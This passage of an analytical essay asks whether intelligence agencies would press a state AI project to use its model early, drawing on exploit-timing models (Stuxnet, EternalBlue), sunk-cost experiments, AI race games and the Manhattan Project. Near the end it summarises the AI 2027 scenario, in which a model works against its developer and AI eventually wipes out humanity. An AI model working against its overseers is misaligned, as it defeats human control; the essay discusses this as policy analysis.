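Lowering persistence from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the value of the exploit by only 15% but reduces the threshold by 72%. An agency with the less durable exploit will therefore use it for much smaller stakes, and it would be right to do so. More stealth also lowers the threshold, because the agency can probably use the exploit again next year.

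Even the patient agency in the first row acts in more than half of all years. Waiting is more worthwhile when a few events matter far more than the rest, as Axelrod and Iliev think is true of international affairs. In their example, the roll of a die sets the payoff. If the payoffs are 1 to 6, w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, the best policy is to act on a roll of 3 or more. If the payoffs instead double with each face, from 1 to 32, the best policy is to act only on a 4 or more. Criminals with stolen credit card numbers are at the other extreme. Their stakes hardly change, so they should act at once and for as long as they can. A signals intelligence agency has daily missions, so it is probably closer to the criminals than an army at peace is.

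### Stuxnet and three other cases

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Axelrod and Iliev judge that its persistence was low because it relied on four zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. If each exploit had a 90% chance of lasting the year and the worm needed all four, the worm would have had only about a 66% chance of lasting that long. Its stealth was good, since it sped up centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them gradually, hid the change from the control panel, and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran was worth much more before it could build a weapon than afterwards. All three considerations favored using the worm early, and this is apparently what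 happened.

The worm caused a delay of about six months, then escaped and infected computers around the world. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets, who studies military cyber forces at ETH Zurich, says that Iranian managers blamed the early failures on their own scientists and fired some of them. If centrifuges failed oddly today, Iran would suspect a cyberattack immediately. When the worm was exposed, the attackers lost four exploits, and any later attack of the same kind would face a more suspicious victim.

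Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had little stealth. It hit 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and cleaned up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev attribute Iran's haste to its need to show that it would not stay passive after Stuxnet. They find China's everyday industrial espionage harder to explain, since the stakes seemed modest. They suggest that China may have expected its exploits to expire soon, or expected some victims not to notice for years.

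In their fourth case, Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early and wasted a durable threat on a minor dispute. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released the captain within three days, and then Japan, the United States and others invested in production outside China. But when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, it still caused shortages abroad, so the threat remained more effective after its first use than Axelrod and Iliev expected.

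These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew what each government had done when they estimated persistence and stealth. By adjusting those two estimates, they could have explained almost any timing.

### EternalBlue and the cost of guessing wrong

An agency has to guess how long an exploit will last, and experts disagree. The security expert Bruce Schneier reports in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that he and two Harvard colleagues studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found that other people rediscover 15 to 20% of them within a year. The RAND Corporation put the figure at 5.7%. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller disputed RAND's findings and put the average shelf life of an exploit at about one year.

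With w = 0.9 and S = 0.3, the RAND figure implies a threshold of about 0.49, and the Harvard figures imply 0.34 to 0.39. If exploits expire at a steady rate and last a year on average, persistence is about 0.37 and the threshold is about 0.04. An agency that believed the seller's estimate would therefore use nearly every exploit immediately. The RAND and Harvard thresholds are probably too high, because an exploit can stop working without anyone rediscovering the flaw, for instance when a new version replaces the faulty code.

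The NSA used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years, according to press reports that Schneier cites. Its staff highly valued the intelligence the tool produced and worried that someone else might obtain the tool. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it in April 2017. By then the NSA had warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March, but many users had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers around the world, including some in hospitals. WannaCry and NotPetya, a second attack that used the leaked tools, each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

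Five years is a long time for an exploit to last, and the NSA may well have been right that few others would find the flaw. But it was wrong about how safely it could store the tool, and rediscovery rates don't measure the risk of theft. A state project would face the same problem on a larger scale, because anyone who stole the model would get every exploit it could find.

Using a tool can also let a rival copy it. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a hacking group that was already using a variant of another tool from the same collection in March 2016, at least a year before the leak. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an attack. The original use was still stealthy by the model's definition, because nobody had repaired the flaw and the tool kept working for its owner, even though a rival could now use it too.

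In the worked example, the holder loses surprisingly little by misjudging persistence. An agency that believes P is 0.9 when it is 0.5 loses about 11% of the exploit's value, and one that makes the opposite mistake loses about 9%. EternalBlue did far more harm than that, but mostly to hospitals and companies, whose losses V does not include. An agency can therefore time its attacks well for its own purposes and still leave the public much worse off.

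### Concealing, revealing and practicing

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an agency can only use its resource or save it. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) considers another option, revealing a capability to deter the adversary or influence what it builds. The capabilities it considers depend on secrecy. Unlike a tank, a way of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working once the enemy learns about it.

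*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) predicts that governments will reveal a capability more readily when they have substitutes for it and when the adversary would struggle to counter it. The paper contrasts two examples from the 1980s. The United States allegedly kept secret a program for disrupting Soviet military command, because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. But it published its intercepts of Soviet air defense communications after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Other sources could replace those intercepts, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures.

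Their main case is the tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States hid its ability to track them, fearing that the Soviets would build quieter ones. A spy ring revealed the ability anyway, and the Soviets moved their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s American officials were openly discussing their renewed ability. Long explained to International Security (2021) that the Americans had become confident that the Soviets could not easily fix the problem, and wanted to show them that the competition was too hard to win.

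This work explains why an agency would guard a unique and fragile capability closely, but it does not count against the objection, because an agency can conceal a capability and still use it. The US Navy was tracking submarines the whole time it kept its ability to do so secret. Britain likewise used Ultra, its intelligence from broken German ciphers, throughout the Second World War while hiding the source. A spy agency that keeps a model secret could still be running it on missions every day, so the project's leaders would not be able to infer from its secrecy how many chips it wanted.

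Long also thinks that governments in a major war will use whatever they have. He sees limited value in revealing a capability in a crisis unless the government can lock in its gains, because the adversary can settle the dispute, fix its weaknesses and return two years later. A project that expected a crisis over Taiwan, for example, would have some reason to keep its best exploits until then.

Waiting, however, gives operators less practice. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has practiced with it in realistic conditions. Smeets told Hear This Idea that some NATO countries' military cyber units have never carried out an attack and can train only on simulated networks, while Russian units have years of combat experience.

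Smeets also distinguishes attacks that can hit any target at any time, which are fairly easy, from attacks that must have a particular effect on a particular target at a set moment. Attacks of the second kind need long preparation. Stuxnet's makers first mapped the Natanz plant and then rebuilt parts of it to test their code. Russia, by contrast, attacked Ukraine with many crude, nearly disposable data-wiping programs. Axelrod and Iliev assume that an agency can wait for high stakes and then act at once. But an agency that has to be inside the network months beforehand needs the model's help long before the crisis, even if it intends to save the attack itself until then.

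### What a frontier model changes

Axelrod and Iliev predicted that a growing market for exploits would lower their persistence, because more people would be searching for the same flaws, and that holders would respond by using their exploits sooner. Frontier models have greatly increased this searching. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reports of AI-discovered vulnerabilities were in single or double digits through most of 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500, and its Mythos model has found thousands of serious ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

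Stealth is probably falling too. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of what it was about. A victim that noticed a strange break-in could give its own agents a similar hint. Lower stealth raises the threshold and lower persistence reduces it, so these effects partly cancel out. If P fell from 0.9 to 0.5 while S fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold would be about 0.21 instead of 0.13, but still less than half of the original 0.44.

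The larger change is that a model can replace exploits that stop working. Suppose it finds a substitute for a lost exploit by the following year with probability r. Persistence then rises to P + (1 − P)r and stealth to S + (1 − S)r, which multiplies the gap between them by 1 − r. With r = 0.8, the exploit in the first row of the table has an effective persistence of 0.98 and an effective stealth of 0.86. Its threshold falls from 0.44 to 0.25, and its value nearly triples, from 0.82 to 2.36. The agency would have less reason to save any particular exploit and much more reason to fight for continued access to the model. Green and Long's reasoning supports the same conclusion, since a government has less to lose by risking a capability that it can easily replace. But the search for substitutes uses chips, which this calculation leaves out.

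Flaws may also become harder to replace. Axelrod and Iliev expected new software to keep replenishing the supply. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI discovery of flaws to favor defenders in the long run, after a rough period in 2026 and 2027 while repairs spread slowly. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, likewise reports that AI could leave government hackers with fewer exploits. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the surge in discoveries calls for a new way of deciding which flaws the government keeps. If the supply is about to shrink, agencies have a sound reason to want the model now.

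### The decay of an exploit and the decay of a lead

An exploit stops working when someone repairs the flaw it uses, but the project's lead lasts until a rival builds a comparable model, regardless of which flaws have been repaired. An officer who says that a flaw will be gone by March has given a reason to use the exploit before then, but not to give the agency the model. The project could run the model in its own laboratory and hand over the finished exploit, which would keep an unfinished model out of operational use.

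The decay of the lead is a better argument for using the model itself. The formula applies if P is the chance that the lead survives without operational use and S is the chance that it survives with it. Rivals catch up mostly through their own work, so P and S may be nearly equal, which would put the threshold close to zero. In the earlier illustration, use cut a 12-month lead to 9 months. If those figures are averages, the lead can end at any moment, and the agency decides once a quarter, then P is about 0.78 and S about 0.72. With the discount factor adjusted to a quarter, the threshold is about 0.10. The agency would act in nine quarters out of ten, although doing so would shorten the average lead by 25 percent.

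This result supports the objection because it predicts immediate demand without assuming bias or bureaucratic self-interest. The support is weaker if using the model would provoke rivals much more than that, or if the agency expects one enormous crisis while the lead lasts.

### What the model leaves out

The equation omits safety risk, but it is easy to add. If c is the harm that each use does to the safety work, measured on the same scale as the stakes, then acting brings s − c instead of s, and the threshold becomes c + w(P − S)V, with V recalculated. For the less durable exploit in the table, a harm of 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.13 to about 0.37. An agency that ignored the harm and a project head who counted it would disagree whenever the stakes fell between those numbers, which is about a quarter of the time. Both would be reasoning correctly from their own responsibilities, so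 someone with authority over both would have to settle the dispute, because better analysis could not.

Axelrod and Iliev's model also omits retaliation by the target, although they say that the gains should account for political losses, such as the damage Stuxnet did to the norm against industrial sabotage. They leave a model with two attackers to future research. In such a model, both sides might act sooner, since each would fear that the other would fix the vulnerabilities its exploits depend on, or they might be more cautious, since each would have something to lose.

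Rivalry between agencies can make them stop waiting for higher stakes. Suppose two agencies share the exploit from the first row of the table, each has its own stakes, and two uses in a year are no riskier than one. If the second agency acts in 56% of years, the exploit's persistence for the first agency falls from 0.9 to about 0.57, and that agency's best threshold drops from 0.44 to 0.17. The first agency then acts more often, so the second lowers its own threshold further, and this continues until both act on any stakes at all. A state project could prevent this by giving one person the decision for both agencies, which is an advantage of the single chain of command that Aschenbrenner wants.

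The estimates also come from people with an interest in the answer. Smeets recalls that generals called American cyber operations against the Islamic State highly effective, while Ash Carter, then defense secretary, thought they had achieved little. An agency that wants to act can always say the exploit is about to expire, and outsiders can rarely check. How it uses durable capabilities is more informative. After Stuxnet, the United States prepared Nitro Zeus, a plan to attack Iran's infrastructure if nuclear negotiations failed, and never carried it out. A patient agency would behave like that. An agency that rushed to use a capability nobody else was likely to discover or match for years would show the bias Van Evera describes.

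## Experiments on sunk costs and role-play exercises on AI races

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an agency ignores what its exploit cost to develop. According to the objection, real leaders would find it even harder to hold back because of the money already spent on a state project. In standard economics, such sunk costs should not affect a decision, because the money stays spent whichever option the leader picks.

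Suppose leaders are deciding whether to put a model into operational use now. Let B be the expected benefit, C the expected harm (including harm to the safety work) and M the money already spent. Leaders who ignore sunk costs approve the use if B − C is greater than zero. Leaders influenced by sunk costs approve it if

B − C + kM > 0,

where k is the weight they give to each dollar already spent. The sunk-cost claim is that k is positive and that kM is large enough to change some decisions.

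Much of the research on sunk costs studies escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action because of what one has already put into it. In a state project, escalation would mean paying for another training run, which could happen without the current model ever being used outside the laboratory. Experiments in which people spend more on a failing project are therefore weak evidence about operational use, and experiments on how much people use something they have already bought are much more relevant.

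### Spending more on a failing project

Barry Staw ran the best-known escalation experiment in 1976. He asked 240 business students to act as an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some students chose which part would get the first $10 million, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then read how that part had performed and divided another $20 million. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the same part about $13 million, compared with between about $8 million and $9.5 million in the other groups.

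Staw's experiment shows the effect of being responsible for a failure. It provides little evidence about the effect of a larger sunk cost, because all the students started from the same $10 million. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) make this criticism of escalation research in general in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*. Staw's result applies less well to a state project with a lead and strong models, because that project is not failing. It would apply better to a project whose models had disappointed and whose director wanted a successful mission to show that the idea had been sound.

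The result has also been hard to replicate. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support in a preregistered test, in which the researchers published their plan before collecting data.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) varied the amount of money already spent. In their most famous question, students imagined that they ran an airline company that had invested $10 million in a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when another firm started selling a plane that also evaded radar and was faster and cheaper to run. The students had to decide whether to spend the last 10% of the budget. Other students considered the same rival plane but had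 spent nothing, and had to decide whether to put $1 million into starting their own. Arkes and Blumer's other questions used the same approach.

| Choice | Answers with the sunk cost | Answers in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Spend on the radar-evading plane, as company president | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| The same, judging someone else's company | 37 of 58 (64%) | 2 of 37 (5%) |
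| Take a $100 ski trip over a $50 trip they expect to enjoy more | 33 of 61 (54%) | 44 of 86 (51%), who had won one free trip and could pick either |
| Buy a much better printing press at a bargain price | 43 of 81 (53%), who had just bought a press | 49 of 64 (77%), who had just bought trucks |

The effect in the plane questions was very large, even when the students were judging someone else's company. But students may have assumed that a nearly finished plane still had some value. The ski question, which Arkes and Blumer consider one of their cleanest, looks like weaker evidence. Students who had won a free trip, and so had no money of their own at stake, chose the more expensive trip almost as often as students who had paid for both. Perhaps both groups took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

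Only the printing press question counts against the objection. Students who had just bought a press were less willing to buy a better one, apparently because buying it would make the first look like a waste. Armed services have spent far more on ships, aircraft and existing software than on frontier models. If officers reason like these students, this spending should make them resist a model that makes older equipment look redundant.

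In a follow-up, Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already invested gave an average estimate of 41%, compared with 34% for those who had not. A project director who had spent heavily on a model might think it readier for missions than an outsider would. Even students who had studied sunk costs that semester answered the ski question about the same way as students who had never taken an economics course.

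Later laboratory results are less consistent. Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, built a computer game in which players dig for treasure on an island or pay to move to another one. A player influenced by sunk costs would dig for longer on an island that had cost more to reach. They varied eleven features of the game, including how it displayed information and whether players knew an island's value on arrival, and found a surprisingly small effect that hardly depended on the psychological causes they tested. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk-cost bias in a two-stage investment task. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues read this result as suggesting the reverse effect, in which people are less committed after paying more at the start.

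Other experiments do find the bias. In Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell's *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2020), people who had worked to earn a lottery could exchange it for a better one, and their behavior was consistent with a sunk-cost effect. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) found a sunk-cost effect for mental effort in two experiments. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three 1996 studies on avoiding waste and reproduced the results of two. The bias probably exists, but whether it appears depends on the details of the task.

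### Using what is already paid for

Arkes and Blumer's theater experiment is the most relevant of the classic studies, because everyone in it already owned the tickets and only had to decide how often to go. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theater paid $15, $13 or $8, in a random order set beforehand. The seller told buyers the discounts were part of a promotion. Arkes and Blumer dropped six people who were buying as couples, which left 54.

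In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets. Those with the $2 discount used 3.32 and those with the $7 discount used 3.29. In the second half the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18. The differences were no longer statistically significant, so the effect lasted about six months.

This is a small experiment to rely on so heavily. Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, and neither first-half difference would have passed the usual 5% threshold in an ordinary two-sided test. The size of the discount also made no difference, although buyers who paid $8 should have gone less often than those who paid $13 if people use things more because they cost more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, and Camerer and Weber (1998) in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, raise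 the objection that buyers may have taken a discount as a hint that the plays were not very good. But this explanation also wrongly predicts that the $8 buyers would go less often than the $13 buyers, because a larger discount is a stronger hint.

Larger field experiments mostly found no sunk cost effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues list null results for a water purifier, mosquito nets and tutoring sessions. An exception was a study in Ecuador, which found higher attendance at schools where students had to pay for their uniforms. All of these studies relied on discounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that people may treat a discount as a pleasant gain, and that a sunk cost may affect behavior only when it is high enough to feel like a loss.

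They tested this with 1,806 people online, who bought a ticket to a paid counting task. Buyers knew in advance that the price would be set at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, so they had no reason to take it as a sign of quality. Paying $2 more kept people at the task 1.1 minutes longer, about 8% of the 13.8-minute average. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test, though it was significant in some variations of the analysis. In a second experiment, covering 11,328 YouTube videos, they varied how long viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement. A longer wait did not make people watch more of the video overall, partly because more of them left before it started.

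Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 samples and separated decisions to use something already paid for from decisions to spend more. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations for use (38 samples) and 0.44 for further spending (62 samples), and the difference was not statistically significant. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, an effect of 0.58 means that a random person from the high-cost group would use the purchase more than a random person from the low-cost group about 66% of the time. The online experiment's effect of 0.09 gives about 53%, where 50% would mean no effect.

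The large online experiment is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the average, which combines many small studies, mostly of imagined situations. Small studies with striking results are also easier to publish. Roth and colleagues also found that the effect on use fades with time after payment, while the effect on further spending grows. For a state project, this suggests that sunk costs would do more to keep the training runs going than to get a finished model used in missions.

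*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of some 35 years of research on escalation of commitment, and it compares the many causes researchers have proposed. Roth and colleagues cite it for the point that sunk cost is only one cause. Others include the wish to justify an earlier decision and the pull of a nearly complete project. An observer who sees a costly project continue therefore can't tell from that alone whether the money already spent was the reason.

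Another weakness of this evidence is that the participants were not much like generals or heads of signals intelligence. Most of the data come from students, and Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students familiar with economic decisions. The professionals they describe are bank employees and accountants. The bank employees showed the bias when asked about a vacation they had paid for. The accountants, together with business students, made better decisions about a real estate project than psychology students did.

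### Evidence from basketball

Professional basketball offers evidence about how experienced managers treat sunk costs when a lot is at stake. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. Early choices are scarce, and a team can't get one back if the player disappoints. Playing time shows how much the team uses the player it chose.

Staw and Hoang reported in 1995 that, after allowing for performance, players got about 23 more minutes on court in their second season for each place earlier they were drafted, and about 14 more in their fifth. Camerer and Weber expected the effect to disappear under better statistical controls. They studied 229 players and accounted for the quality of each player's substitutes, an outside scout's opinion and the chance that draft position predicts future performance. The effect remained, but it was about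 half as large and was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons.

*Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (Leeds, Leeds and Motomura, 2013) compared NBA players on either side of the line between the first and second rounds of the draft, where the team's financial commitment drops sharply, and found that the round had little or no effect on playing time. *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (University of Guelph, 2019) describes a study of salaries, which stay relevant every season, unlike draft positions. When two players performed equally well, the better-paid one played slightly more.

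NBA managers get feedback after every game and can see players' statistics, which should make sunk-cost bias smaller than in a secret project whose results are hard to judge. Even so, these studies are best read as showing a modest effect that fades within a few years. An AI lead of one to three years would fall within that period.

### How much a small bias would matter

The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of the scale. In it, the agencies took 40% of the computing power, rivals cut the lead to 9 months, and the project had the equivalent of 2.7 months of safety work. If sunk costs raised the agencies' use by 8%, as in the online experiment, their share would rise to about 43% and safety work would fall to about 2.6 months. If they raised it by 24%, roughly the theater result, the share would be about 50% and safety work about 2.3 months. Applying percentages from a $2 ticket to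 a project costing billions is a stretch, and k might be quite different there. But on this evidence, sunk costs would add only a little to whatever demand the agencies already had.

Sunk costs could matter more in a close decision. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had bought two identical frozen dinners, one for $3 and the other for $5, and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 of 89 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 dinner. The leaders Aschenbrenner describes would have ambiguous safety measurements and no clear reason to go either way, so a small influence could decide the matter.

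A pause is also less wasteful than the choices in most of these experiments. A theater ticket is worthless after the performance and an unfinished plane may be worth very little, but a model kept in the laboratory for three months still exists afterwards. Roth and colleagues similarly point out that families could store the water purifier, so they felt less pressure to use it up. Leaders would feel more pressure to use a model if they believed the lead was about to end.

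Who paid also matters. Arkes and Blumer illustrate the bias with two friends who have tickets to a football game on the day of a blizzard. One won his ticket in a radio contest and is happy to stay home, while the other paid $12 and wants to go. The customer agencies in a state project would be more like the contest winner, unless the project charged them for access. The sunk-cost claim therefore predicts pressure from the president, the project's director and the legislators who voted for the money, and much less from the agencies themselves. But people seem to honor other people's sunk costs to some extent, as the second row of the table suggests. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect, and also found that the bias was smaller when continuing would hurt someone. That would help a safety team that could say plainly who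 might be harmed.

### When past spending is a good reason

Heavy use of an expensive model would not prove sunk-cost bias. Arkes and Blumer end with the example of Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. Edison realized that making 25% more lamps would add only 2% to costs, because so much of the expense was already sunk, and he sold the extra lamps in Europe at a profit. A trained model is similar when chips are not scarce. Training it is expensive but answering one more question costs very little, so a perfectly rational agency would use it a lot.

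The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued in 2010, as summarized by Leeds and colleagues, that people often have sound reasons to let past spending influence their decisions. One reason is that when a project's returns are uncertain, high initial costs may be a sign that it could bring in a lot later. A government that paid for an enormous training run presumably had some reason to expect a useful model, though the model's actual performance should soon replace that guess.

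Reputation is another reason to continue a project. Some investments pay off only if many people make them, and a person known for finishing what they start can persuade others to join. An allied government might hesitate to share chips or intelligence with an American project that had often stopped before. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon also describe public and private leaders who protect their reputations by continuing to invest in order to hide a poor decision, which is rational for them but comes at the public's expense.

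In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that participants rated people who kept investing in a project as more competent, warmer and more confident than people who stopped. The ratings reversed when there had been no earlier investment. A director who privately thought sunk costs irrelevant could therefore still expect to look weak for pausing an expensive project.

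McAfee, Mialon and Mialon's remaining reason is that past spending leaves less money for alternatives. A government that has put most of its AI budget into one project may therefore have to keep using the model it has. Of their reasons, this seems the most persuasive when applied to a state project, because once the project had absorbed the competing companies, an agency dissatisfied with its model could not easily buy another at home.

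All of these give a rational leader reason to keep a project going, but the first two give less reason to use its models before the safety work is done. A leader who wants a reputation for finishing projects might even have reason to wait, if the government had announced from the start that safety work was part of the plan.

### Bias and budgets

Agencies have to ask a legislature for money every year, which could push them toward early use of an AI capability even if nobody in them had the sunk-cost bias. In 1981, when the U.S. Congress was deciding whether to keep funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Jeremiah Denton argued that stopping a project with $1.1 billion already invested would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars." Arkes and Blumer quote this as an example of sunk-cost reasoning, but they admit that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives.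 Denton represented Alabama, where part of the waterway runs, and the argument was useful to anyone who wanted the project, whether or not they believed it.

In an interview that Arkes and Blumer quote, a nuclear industry executive explained that the trick was to start building new plants before opponents noticed, because nobody would stop them after "a million tons of steel and concrete" were in the ground. This strategy deliberately exploits other people's sunk-cost bias. An agency could do the same by putting a model into many missions early, so that the next year's budget hearing would be about whether to take away a working tool.

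The usual historical example, the two billion dollars spent on the atomic bomb, has the same ambiguity. Leaders who expected Congress to ask what the money had bought had reason to worry about the answer, regardless of how they felt about waste.

If bias causes the pressure, it should be strongest among the people who approved the spending and weaken when someone new takes over. If budgets cause it, the pressure should continue under a new director, who would face the same hearing. It should also rise before each vote and fall if the project had guaranteed funding for several years. Secrecy would matter too. An agency with a classified budget answers to fewer legislators, but those few may press harder because they can't show the public anything.

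Evidence that replacing leaders reduces escalation is suggestive at best. Camerer and Weber describe a study of banks in which manager turnover was associated with writing off bad loans, but they point out that new managers may simply have had a different opinion of the loans. The mixed 2022 replication listed by FORRT tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

This research comes closest to intelligence agencies in its discussion of the CIA's interrogation program after the September 2001 attacks. *Wronging past rights*, a paper on sunk costs and moral judgment, notes that the government spent well over $300 million on the program, not counting staff, and continued it for years despite early reports that the methods did not prevent attacks. The paper suggests that the sunk-cost bias may often explain such persistence. The bias may have contributed, but the need for justification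 and honest error fit the case about equally well. Officials who stopped the program would have invited questions about why they had started it, and some of them believed that it worked.

For a state project, the remedy depends on whether escalation comes from bias or from budget pressure. Roth and colleagues suggest that companies can reduce escalation by spreading responsibility among several people and requiring managers to justify decisions to outsiders. That seems sensible against bias, but it might backfire under budget pressure, because the outsiders would be the legislators who want to see results. Funding the safety work separately, and counting it as a result, would address that pressure more directly.

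### Role-play exercises on AI races

Unlike these experiments, role-play exercises involve a lead, a foreign rival or an agency with its own demands, although they are much less controlled. The longest-running is Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies while the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. The facilitators saw races destabilize the simulated world, and saw players reach international agreements that often came under strain.

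This is some evidence that people in these roles feel pressure to race. It is weaker evidence about a state project, because the game starts with rival companies and a merged project exists only if players create one. The facilitators also reported recurring patterns from memory and notes. They did not randomly assign some groups a larger lead and compare the results, so we can't tell from the games whether a secure lead makes people more willing to wait.

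AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a state project of sorts. A leading American company called OpenBrain discovers signs that its newest model is working against it, with a Chinese rival only about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. The other ending is more or less the hopeful case for a state project. The committee decides to slow down, the government transfers computing power from other American companies to OpenBrain, and researchers use the larger lead to build models whose reasoning they can check.

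The writers finished the disastrous ending first, then wrote the other to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. The committee could decide either way without contradicting anything earlier in the story, but because the writers chose both outcomes, the scenario can't be used to estimate how often a real committee would slow down. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Exercises that now start from the scenario can't independently confirm it, because their players are given the narrow lead, the stolen model and the suspicious AI that the writers chose.

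Such assumptions can determine the result. If the designers put a rival two months behind, a player who waits three months loses, so most players will presumably not wait. If safety research works after a fixed amount of effort under the rules, players will learn to invest that effort. Players also know that the game ends in a few hours, so they have little reason to save a capability for later, and they won't have to justify their spending to a committee.

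Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined 26 declassified American political-military games from the Cold War and found that elite players, including officials, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. The taboo against using nuclear weapons is far stronger than any against hacking or intelligence analysis, so players might use an AI model much more freely. Still, these games are a reason not to assume that players will use any powerful capability an exercise gives them.

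A better exercise could test the objection fairly cheaply. One player would run the project, another would speak for the customer agencies, and a third would control the budget. Every group would get the same model and unresolved safety problem, but the organizers would randomly tell some groups that the project had cost $5 billion and others $500 billion. They would also vary the project's lead, from three months to three years. If the groups told the higher figure put the model into operational use sooner, that would be direct evidence for the sunk-cost claim. If groups with a long lead used the model just as soon as groups with a short one, there would be much less reason to hope that a state project would use its lead to work on safety.

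## The atomic bomb: from project to use and military custody, 1942–1954

Unlike those exercises, the Manhattan Project involved real money, a real war and officials who would have to explain their decisions afterwards. It is also the closest precedent for a state AI project. The government paid for it, the Army ran it in secret, and for four years no other country could match what it produced. The government used the bomb in 1945, three weeks after the first test. But from 1947 to 1951, President Harry Truman kept the finished weapons from the armed services despite their repeated requests.

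### Cost and timing

When the Army put Leslie Groves, a construction officer, in charge in September 1942, it expected the project to cost less than $100 million. In the part of his memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), Groves compares that sum to the Army's spending on construction in an ordinary week. According to WGBH, the final cost was $2 billion, about twenty times as much. In Freed and Groves (1963), an interview for a television documentary, Groves recalls that more than 600,000 people passed through the project. Hardly any of them knew what it was for, and President Franklin Roosevelt did not tell the State Department about it.

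The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, took place on July 16, 1945. Twenty-one days later, on August 6, an American crew bombed Hiroshima, and another bombed Nagasaki on August 9. The project was planning an attack before Trinity. The Hiroshima bomb used a simpler design that nobody tested at full scale, and in April *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* had predicted that it would be ready about August 1. Trinity tested the more difficult plutonium design used on Nagasaki. The supply of bombs and the weather over Japan determined the dates of both bombings.

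The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on August 29, 1949, about 1,500 days after the first American test. The United States first used the bomb 21 days into that lead, or 1.4% of the way through. In 1945 nobody knew how long the lead would last, and the people in charge weren't trying to use it for safety.

### Why the work continued after Germany's defeat

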